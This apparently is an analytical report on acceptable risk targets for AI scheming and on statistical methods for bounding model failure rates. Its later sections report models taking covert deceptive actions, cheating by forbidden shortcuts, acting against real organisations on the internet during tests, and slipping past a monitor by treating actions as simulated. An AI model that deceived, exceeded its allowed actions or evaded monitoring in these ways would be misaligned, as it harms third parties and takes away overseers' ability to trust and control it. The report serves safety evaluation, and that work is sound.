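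Under this proposal, the target would have a limited role because the estimates are so unreliable. A company would use it mainly to decide which capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards. It could also compare a model's estimated risk with the target directly, as only one consideration among several. For example, exceeding the target might oblige the company to inform its board or run further tests. An estimate below one percent could contribute to a decision to release a model, but would not be enough to decide the matter on its own.

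Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers 0.25 percent roughly acceptable as the total existential risk from an AI company over its lifetime. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss, such as humanity losing control over its own future. Greenblatt derives the figure by weighing the dangers of AI against the deaths that occur while the world waits for its benefits. Each year, about 0.7 percent of the world's population dies, as do about 0.2 percent of people under 50 in rich countries. He calls the 0.25 percent figure a guess and is sympathetic to a higher one, such as one percent.

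He also sees a problem with giving each company its own allowance, since the total risk would then grow with the number of companies. He would prefer something like a cap-and-trade system, in which the whole industry shares a permanent budget of about 0.25 percent. With invented numbers, five equal companies would receive 0.05 percent each, and if each released 20 models, each model could use 0.0025 percent. If a schemer had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the limit on a model's probability of scheming would be 0.025 percent, one-fortieth of the hypothetical developer's one percent.

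Greenblatt also discusses looser targets of one and five percent. An argument for five percent would be easier to make, but he expects it would still require protecting the model from theft by the most capable governments. He also doubts that such an argument would change much, because a company that failed to show its risk was below five percent would probably carry on anyway. He therefore thinks an ordinary risk analysis would often serve as well as a safety case.

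Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued for a far stricter level, on the order of 1 in 100 million a year for human extinction. He reasons from nuclear power, where regulators require meltdowns to be rare even though they would kill far fewer people. His figure is 10,000 times stricter than the NRC's guideline for core damage, but about 8,000 times more lenient than the British criterion extended to the whole world.

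Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has called on companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a highly advanced AI escapes human control. In 2025 he and three of his students estimated that it would exceed 90 percent in a race to build such systems. The constant only estimates the risk, so a separate target is needed to set the acceptable level. Tegmark hopes that if several companies publish similar figures, governments will be willing to set common safety rules.

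The name refers to Arthur Compton, who led part of the American atomic bomb project. Some of the project's physicists wondered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Some retellings give the threshold as one in three million, which is about nine times stricter.

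Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, later denied that there had ever been such a probability. He, Emil Konopinski and others had compared the energy the reactions could release with the energy the air would lose and, as Homeland Security Newswire recounts, found that the reactions could not sustain themselves. If Bethe was right, the story is a poor precedent for a numerical target. The physicists went ahead because they had ruled out the mechanism, and nobody has a comparable calculation that rules out scheming.

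The table below converts these proposals into limits on the probability of scheming, again assuming that a schemer has a 10 percent chance of causing the catastrophe. The limits are based on one model in the period, or 20 over a company's lifetime.

| Highest acceptable chance of catastrophe | Highest acceptable chance of scheming per model |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent over a set period (the example that Clymer and colleagues give) | 1 percent |
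| 0.25 percent over a company's lifetime | 1 in 800 |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 in a million (the figure in the Compton story) | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1 in 100 million a year (Russell) | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 830 billion a year (the extended British criterion) | 1 in 83 billion |

The proposals cover different periods and catastrophes, so the table compares them only roughly. But the highest and lowest limits differ by a factor of about 830 million, far more than these details could explain. "Below one percent" would just meet the most lenient target and none of the others.

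### Benefits, rivals and consent

The strict targets don't account for what the world would lose by waiting. Suppose a new AI system would prevent a tenth of all deaths, which is an invented and very optimistic number. About 58 million people, or 0.7 percent of the population, die each year, so a year's delay would mean about 5.8 million more deaths, or 0.07 percent of the population. If we count only people alive today, the delay is worth it when it reduces the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.07 percentage points. By this measure, a developer should wait a year if that would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

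The same reasoning makes a target of 1 in a trillion look absurd. Reducing the yearly risk from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 830 billion would save an average of 0.8 lives. At 5.8 million preventable deaths a year, a delay of about five seconds would result in more deaths than that.

This calculation is much too simple to produce a target. It leaves out future generations, whose loss would justify a longer delay. It also assumes that the system brings the benefits and that waiting makes it safer. If the system prevented one death in a thousand instead of one in ten, the break-even reduction would fall from 0.07 to 0.0007 percentage points. Still, I cannot see how anyone who gives the benefits any weight could choose a target near 1 in a trillion, or how anyone could accept one percent per model if a modest delay would reduce it.

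Koessler and colleagues point out that shipping regulators have tried to weigh expected deaths against benefits to society explicitly. They measured benefit by company revenue, used aviation data to work out how much benefit should accompany each expected death, and applied that ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since a scientific discovery may be worth far more to the world than to the company that made it.

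Competition provides another argument for a looser target. A relatively careful company might increase the total risk by stopping, if less careful companies then took the lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its work carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe and its rivals' work carries 10 percent, but that its safety research would bring the rivals' risk down to 8 percent. The total risk is about 8.9 percent if the company continues and 10 percent if it stops. Greenblatt accepts an argument of this kind, and so does not think that a notably responsible company should always pause when it fails to prove a low risk.

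But every company can say this about the others. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies measure their own risk against what they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the rest to. Greenblatt mostly avoids this problem by attributing to each company the full risk it imposes, even when another company's AI would have caused the same disaster anyway, just as three people who shoot a man at the same moment have each committed murder. The careful company in the example would have to report a risk of one percent. It could then argue separately that going ahead was the lesser evil, which may justify its decision but doesn't make the risk acceptable.

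OpenAI makes a related case for shared rules. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in December 2026 that pausing training of its most capable models had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A common target would remove some of that disadvantage.

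It is unclear who has the right to accept such a risk. Airline passengers choose to fly. People who live near a nuclear plant may not have chosen to, but they can usually vote for the government that licenses it, and the NRC consulted the public on its safety goals. An AI catastrophe could kill people in countries that had no say over the developer. It is impossible to get consent from each of them, and if one person's refusal were enough to stop a project, no target above zero would be acceptable.

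Koessler and colleagues regard government regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set the target. OpenAI's leaders have moved towards this view, at least in principle. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that the decision to let AI improve itself must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". In the December proposals, its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A national regulator would still be accepting a risk on behalf of people in other countries, which is a reason to prefer an international target or, failing that, a stricter national one.

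### What companies and lawmakers had set by December 2026

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out the point at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable. They could define that point by estimates of risk, model capabilities, or several other factors, and they have mostly chosen capabilities. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, which tests AI models, counted twelve company safety policies and described their purpose as keeping risks at "an acceptable level". None of the main company or legal documents published by December 2026 gives a maximum probability of scheming, or of a catastrophe caused by scheming.

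In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of possible safety cases for more capable models. It wrote that a safety case should ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe, but it declined to choose a target because the choice would depend on information it did not yet have. It also declined to put probabilities on the steps of its arguments. Anthropic thought that none of the sketches fully dealt with the danger of a model sabotaging its developer's work, so there would have been little to apply a numerical target to.

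OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no number for its probability. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

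In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers much smaller disasters, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI writes that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from loss of control, and that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". To decide what is acceptable, it sorts models into three tiers by capability. A model in the second tier for loss of control can reliably evade detection, even when a monitor reads its reasoning. A model in the third tier can work autonomously for long periods and is so stealthy that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control.

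OpenAI adds a safety margin by treating a model as having reached a tier whenever the company cannot rule that out. This rule is cautious about capabilities, but a reader can't infer from it whether OpenAI would accept a one percent chance of scheming from a model in the second tier. The company calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

OpenAI's later statements describe the arguments and safeguards it wants. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover one stage of training and leave out deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. They recommend thresholds that would block further work if a model too often recognised that it was being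 tested. Such a threshold could be a number, but it would limit how often testers observe that recognition, and a further argument would be needed to derive a probability of scheming from it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a review before each new stage, at which the company judges whether its combined protections are "sufficient".

The European Union's AI Act requires measures against the most serious risks to take account of both severity and probability, but it sets no figure for either. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Under the code, they define measurable tiers of risk in terms of their models' capabilities, and may add estimates of risk. They must justify the level of risk they accept, but they choose that level themselves.

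California's law, like OpenAI's framework, uses 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage to identify a catastrophe. The British criterion also uses 50 deaths, but unlike California's law, it specifies how often an accident of that size could happen before it became intolerable.

OpenAI's proposals for future rules also address only capabilities. In September, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, asked Congress for mandatory "capability-based" regulation (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). In December, Altman and Brockman suggested limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Even a perfect measure of this kind would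 show only how capable a model was, and two models with the same perplexity could have very different chances of scheming.

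## Bounding a failure rate when tests show no failures

A claim of "below one percent" is easiest to support with evidence when it refers to a failure rate, because testers can run the model many times and count the failures. Suppose the hypothetical developer gives its model 1,000 tasks, looks for attempts to switch off the monitoring software, and finds none. This result shows only that the true rate is unlikely to be above some upper bound. The rate could be zero, but it could also be 1 in 5,000, since a model with that rate would get through 1,000 tasks without a failure 82 percent of the time.

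### The zero-failure bound

Call the failure rate p. The chance that a single run goes well is 1 − p, and if the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all go well is (1 − p)^n. A model that fails in one percent of runs has a 37 percent chance of passing 100 of them, but only a 5 percent chance of passing 299. To get a bound with 95 percent confidence, the developer finds the failure rate at which a clean result would have had a 5 percent chance:

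(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When the failure rate p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−pn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, pn must be about 3, so the bound is roughly three divided by the number of runs. The developer's 1,000 clean runs support a bound of 0.3 percent.

| Bound on the failure rate | Clean runs needed at 95 percent confidence | Clean runs needed at 99 percent confidence |
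|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

Raising the confidence level takes fairly few extra runs, but a bound ten times lower always takes ten times as many. At a hypothetical $5 per run, the developer could support a bound of one percent for about $1,500 and a bound of one in a million for about $15 million.

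The 95 percent confidence level is easy to mistake for the probability that the failure rate is below the bound. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), a study of self-driving cars, distinguishes the two. The probability also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

The developer must also fix the number of runs in advance and count every batch. If its plan allowed one failure, it would need 473 runs to claim an upper bound of one percent. It cannot keep testing new snapshots of the model until one completes 299 runs without a failure, because if 14 snapshots all had a failure rate of exactly one percent, the chance that at least one would pass is about 51 percent.

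### What has to be true of the tests

The bound assumes that the runs are independent, and repeated runs of the same prompt may not be. Suppose the developer's 1,000 runs consist of 20 prompts used 50 times each, and each prompt either always triggers the failure or never does. The developer then has only 20 independent tests, and its bound is 14 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

The bound also assumes that test conditions match the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's reliability depends on its environment. The same operating system can fail much more often at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to predict its reliability at one site from tests at another. If the hypothetical developer took its 1,000 tasks from its own engineers, the bound would not apply to outside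 customers' use. A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them also violates this assumption, and adding more runs of the same kind doesn't help.

Finally, the bound depends on testers recognising failures. If they catch only half of the failures, 299 clean runs support a bound of two percent, and if they catch a tenth, the bound is ten percent. The developer can estimate the share of obvious failures that testers catch by planting some and counting how many they find. The share is much harder to estimate for covert behaviour, because planted examples may be easier to spot than real ones.

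### Rates too low to test

Two 1993 papers showed how far testing falls short of demonstrating the reliability required of safety-critical software. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system at that limit fails once every 10 billion hours on average. With ten copies running, the expected wait for the first failure would be a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. With 10,000 copies it would be about 114 years, and a single failure would be a very poor basis for an estimate.

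Engineers had hoped to save time by fixing each bug as it appeared, plotting how the failure rate fell, and extrapolating from the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. For one program, the extrapolated rate reached the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so removing them helps little. In some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the developer can't simply count a program's record before a repair as evidence that the repaired version is reliable.

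Butler and Finelli also rejected running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if they had failed independently. Testing is unlikely to reveal such shared failures in very reliable programs. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, testers who ran them for 100 years would most likely never see it happen.

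In 1993, Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a flight system. An AI developer that ran a million copies of its model could complete 10 billion hours of testing in little more than a year, if it could pay for the computing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their own earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheaper computing has made very long tests feasible. They argue that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the testing equipment works and whether the automatic check on the program's answers is right. The hypothetical developer would learn little from three billion clean runs if the model behaved differently in use or its testers couldn't recognise covert failures.

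### How little a clean record promises

Littlewood and Strigini's own result in 1993 concerned the next stretch of use. They imagined an observer who knows nothing about a program's failure rate, and so considers every value equally plausible, and who then sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and only a 9 percent chance of lasting another 10,000. The same reasoning applies to runs. After 1,000 clean runs, the next run is about 99.9 percent likely to be clean, but there is only a 50 percent chance that the next 1,000 will all be clean. To be 95 percent sure that its model would get through a million runs without a failure, the hypothetical developer would first need about 19 million clean runs.

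Someone who knows more about the program can start with a stronger belief, but then most of the final confidence comes from that belief. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an observer who wants to conclude, after a 1,000-hour test, that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours. In one version, the observer must already put the chance at 46 percent before the test, so the test adds only four percentage points.

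A good record with earlier products doesn't justify a strong enough belief either. If all ten programs a company has produced with its method were reliable enough, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will be too is 11 in 12. This calculation generously assumes that the new program is comparable to the old ones.

Aviation regulators avoided the problem by excluding software faults from their limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. For software, the guidelines prescribed good engineering practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that the regulators still needed a very low failure probability and had merely stopped asking anyone to demonstrate it. Some requirements have since become stricter. By 2011, the protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with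 once in 10 million for the corresponding system at Sizewell B twenty years earlier.

The lowest failure probability that anyone can demonstrate for software depends on how much testing the developer can do and on what it already knows about the system. Other writers often credit Littlewood and Strigini with proposing a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, but the two deny having done so.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

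Existing knowledge can reduce the number of tests needed, but a standard Bayesian calculation requires the analyst to assign a probability to every range of possible failure rates. Few people can justify such detailed beliefs, and when the tests show no failures, the probabilities the analyst made up can determine the answer. Researchers in software reliability therefore developed conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only the beliefs the analyst can defend. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) presents an early version for a claim made by a single expert.

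In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the analyst first states a partial belief, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some very low goal. The analyst then considers every probability distribution that fits this belief and reports the one that gives the least support to the claim.

When a test shows no failures, the worst case turns out to be simple. The 90 percent sits exactly at the goal, which is the highest rate the belief allows. The other 10 percent sits just above the bound that the developer wants to claim. A much higher rate would be less of a threat to the claim, because a system that bad would probably have failed during the test. A system that only just misses the bound is the hardest to tell apart from one that meets it. If θ is the starting confidence, ε the goal and p the claimed bound, the confidence after n clean runs is at least:

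θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Zhao and colleagues apply this to a company that wants to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its self-driving cars kill people no more often than human drivers do. The human rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An earlier RAND Corporation study used the zero-failure bound to calculate that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which Strigini (2021) equates to 100 cars driving day and night for 12.5 years. Zhao and colleagues assume that the company aimed to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers and had some confidence that it had succeeded.

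The table shows the mileage they calculated for starting confidences of 90 and 10 percent. The other figures come from applying their formula to a starting confidence of 50 percent and to the hypothetical developer. That developer wants to claim a failure rate below one percent and has an invented goal of 1 in 10,000.

| Starting confidence that the goal has been met | Miles without a death | Clean runs of the AI model |
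|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 69 million | 76 |
| 50 percent | 273 million | 296 |
| 10 percent | 476 million | 517 |
| None used (zero-failure bound) | 275 million | 299 |

A strong belief reduces the testing to about a quarter, and a weak one makes it considerably longer, so the developer has to justify its 90 percent confidence. Zhao and colleagues had in mind backup systems that bring a car to a safe stop and are simple enough for engineers to verify by ordinary methods. An AI developer might make a similar case for an access control that blocks an action outright, but it would have much more difficulty justifying 90 percent confidence in the model's weights.

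The method can never support a bound below the developer's original goal, however many clean runs the developer collects, because they stated no belief about rates lower than that. Failures also increase the testing needed. After 43 deaths, a company with 90 percent starting confidence would need about 79 billion miles to show that its cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, compared with 5 billion by the classical method.

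Zhao and colleagues also consider what happens when the company replaces the car's software. Suppose it is 80 percent confident that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. A clean record for the old version at first reduces the testing that the new version needs, but beyond a certain point a longer record increases it. An extremely long clean record suggests that the old version was almost perfect, and in the worst case, that is true only if the new version is worse. A frontier developer therefore cannot assume that a predecessor's clean record will carry over to its new model.

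*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) later extended the approach to tests that may not be independent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the results approach those of an ordinary Bayesian calculation as the analyst specifies more of the starting belief. The pessimism therefore comes from what the analyst leaves unspecified, and better evidence about the system reduces it.

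A small doubt can dominate the estimated chance of failure. In an example from Strigini (2025), an analyst is 90 percent sure that a system's chance of an accident per mission is 1 in 10 million, but thinks it could otherwise be 1 in 100. The overall chance is about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the 10 percent doubt. Safe operation under close supervision gradually reduces that figure. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) therefore proposes introducing a new system on a small scale and expanding its use as the record of safe operation grows. A developer could do this with a frontier model, provided that the developer could survive a failure during the early stages.

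### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

All these methods count a run as either a failure or a success. But a language model's answers vary randomly, so a prompt that produced a harmless answer might have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to predict failures too rare to appear in a test.

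For each prompt, the researchers measure the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They either sample many answers or, with less computation, calculate the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer. The worst prompt in a thousand usually has a higher probability than the worst in a hundred, and the researchers found that this increase follows a regular pattern. They therefore fit a line to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to the number of prompts expected in use.

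The line is straight when the number of prompts is on a logarithmic scale and the probability p is converted into the score −log(−log p). This means that each tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent of the probability by the same proportion. As an invented example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the worst in 10,000 should have a probability of about 10^−2.7, or 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 10^−1.8, or 1 in 60. Even if the behaviour never occurred in the test, the developer could expect some users to find prompts that trigger it fairly often.

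The researchers tested the method on Anthropic models from 2024. In the main experiments they generated up to 100,000 prompts asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared them with what happened across 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. In one comparison they highlight, from 900 prompts to 90,000, the figure was 86 percent. The forecast was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts.

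They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a deployment would be harmful. With 1,000 test prompts and deployments of up to 500,000 prompts, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. The forecasts are useful for deciding where to look for trouble, but much too imprecise to distinguish a 0.5 percent chance from a 5 percent chance.

Another experiment tested answers more closely related to misalignment. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, and then asked the model multiple-choice questions in which the unwanted answers involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. When none of the sets of instructions in the test had made the model choose the unwanted answer, the forecasts of how often other sets would do so were wrong by a factor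 of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. The researchers caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in more open-ended situations.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* also describes an earlier attempt, from 2024, by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton. They used artificially constructed prompts to forecast how often a model's most likely output would be one specific token (a word or part of a word). Jones and colleagues forecast whole behaviours on more realistic prompts, although they extrapolated by at most a factor of about a thousand. They expect the method to work for larger deployments, but have not tested it on millions or billions of prompts.

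The hypothetical developer could not use such a forecast as an upper bound, because it comes without a confidence level. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as a future improvement. They also assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same source. If a model misbehaved only after seeing a cue that was missing from every test prompt, the measured probabilities might all be near zero, and the forecast would be too low. The method works best for failures that become gradually more likely from one prompt to the next, such as when a user keeps rephrasing a forbidden request.

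### When a bounded failure rate is enough

Some uses can tolerate a failure rate of one percent. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) adopts AI researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes settings. A setting is low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. To check this, the developer multiplies the greatest loss any one decision could cause by the number of decisions the model makes before it can be retrained. The product must be small compared with everything at stake.

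Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bad decision by a customer-service model costs at most $50 and that the company retrains the model after every 10,000 decisions. If all 10,000 were bad, the company would lose at most $500,000. With a failure rate below one percent, it should expect to lose less than $5,000. It can then review the mistakes, correct the model and keep using it.

Buhl and colleagues apply this idea to a model that does AI research inside the company that built it. The model works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. To limit the share of dishonest answers, the company trains the model through debates in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judges them, and it continues this training while the model is in use. The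 argument depends, among other conditions, on the model not deliberately underperforming in training. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make the argument convincingly yet.

In such a setting, the developer only has to show that the permitted failures cannot add up to a disaster. A low average failure rate doesn't show this if the model can choose when to fail. A one percent failure rate allows ten bad pieces of code in 1,000. Ten random bugs may be harmless, but the model could do harm by choosing ten that disable the company's access controls. Buhl and colleagues use the regular reset, among other measures, to try to stop a model from coordinating its failures.

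For decisions where one failure could be catastrophic, a low average failure rate is not enough, and the developer would have no opportunity to retrain the model afterward. A model with a one percent failure rate would almost certainly fail at least once in 1,000 such decisions. If a regulator allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of any failure in a million decisions, the failure rate would have to be below 1 in 10 billion. To support that bound with 95 percent confidence, the developer would need about 30 billion test runs without a failure, under conditions that matched real use.

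Littlewood and Strigini suggested changing the system around the software so that nobody has to rely on such a low failure rate. Under British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, for example, engineers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that had to be safer than that also needed separate safety mechanisms. An AI developer could similarly require a person to approve any irreversible action, and use about 30,000 test runs without a failure to support a bound of 1 in 10,000 for the model alone. The developer would then need evidence that the person would notice and refuse a bad action.

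## What failure data exist for frontier models

By December 2026, AI developers and outside testers had published enough counts of misbehaviour for the hypothetical developer to compare its own results with real ones. The published rates, none of which measures how many models are schemers, range from about one in 70 million to more than four in five. Most of the variation comes from what the testers counted and how hard they tried to provoke it.

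### Covert actions before and after training

The published figures that come closest to measuring scheming are from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which counted covert actions, meaning that a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read written rules against deception and reason about them before acting. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built independently of the training material.

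The training reduced the rate of covert actions from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. Both trained models would meet a limit of one percent. But these rates are averages over situations that researchers invented, which may occur far more or far less often in real use. On conversations that resembled ordinary ChatGPT use, the training only cut deception from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. OpenAI measured that rate differently, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a developer that quoted only the 0.4 percent would be omitting the less favorable result.

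The fall in covert actions may mean that the training removed the models' tendency to deceive, or that it taught them to hide it better. OpenAI acknowledges that the two would look the same from the outside.

### Unsanctioned actions in British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has counted a broader class of failures. In July 2026 it reported how often five models cheated in its cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI defines cheating as taking an action that is out of scope or explicitly prohibited in order to achieve the task's goal. This includes openly taking a forbidden shortcut, so cheating need not involve deception. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less,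 which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter a great deal.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by agents, which are models that work through a task on their own over many steps. In 10 of the runs (8.2 percent), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small counts than the simplest textbook formula, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4.5 to 14.4 percent.

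This interval describes an average over seven models that behaved very differently. Nine of the 10 runs involved Claude Mythos 5, and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95 percent interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21 percent | 11 to 35 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3 percent | 0.5 to 15 percent |
| The five other models together | 0 of 44 | 0 percent | 0 to 8 percent |

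The test conditions probably raised these rates. AISI left the internet connection open and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. It did not tell the agents to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task appear unsolvable within its scope. This explains only part of the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

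The count also depends on what AISI considered unsanctioned. OpenAI reports that one of Sol's two actions failed and that there is no evidence that any outside system responded to it. AISI counted it because it involved outside services and the task did not require it. This is a reasonable rule for a safety test, but a regulator who wanted to count only actual harm would leave the action out.

In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (the shared code that other programs rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2 percent of runs for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3 percent for Sol. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were again switched off for the Astra tests.

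OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI found that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. In a much larger test, Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 simulated tasks, or about 1 in 1,600, and Sol received 73 flags. Astra's failure rate is therefore 0, 0.06 or 29.2 percent, depending on the test.

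### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 runs. The incidents involved six runs, because four runs attacked the same company. The rate is therefore about 1 in 23,500 counting runs, or 1 in 47,000 counting incidents.

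The 141,006 runs are those in which Claude could have obtained internet access, so neither figure is a failure rate. In the six bad runs, a configuration mistake gave Claude access even though Anthropic's prompt said it had none. The rate of misbehavior in that situation is six divided by the number of runs in which the situation arose. If there were 600 such runs (an invented number), the rate would be one percent. BTW Media also objects that the 141,006 runs differ in model, date, configuration and opportunity, and treats the number as the scope of a review.

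The incident count was also incomplete. In August, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. About 9.2 million contained signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found no further incidents of similar severity.

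That makes seven bad runs in 481 million, or 1 in 69 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000 even though Anthropic had found an additional bad run, because about 98 percent of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access. A developer could always get a low rate by adding runs in which the failure was impossible.

Anthropic also checked whether one of its existing monitors would have detected the incidents. For Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 percent. A failure count that relies on such a monitor will be too low for the models whose reasoning is most misleading.

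### How much the scenario matters

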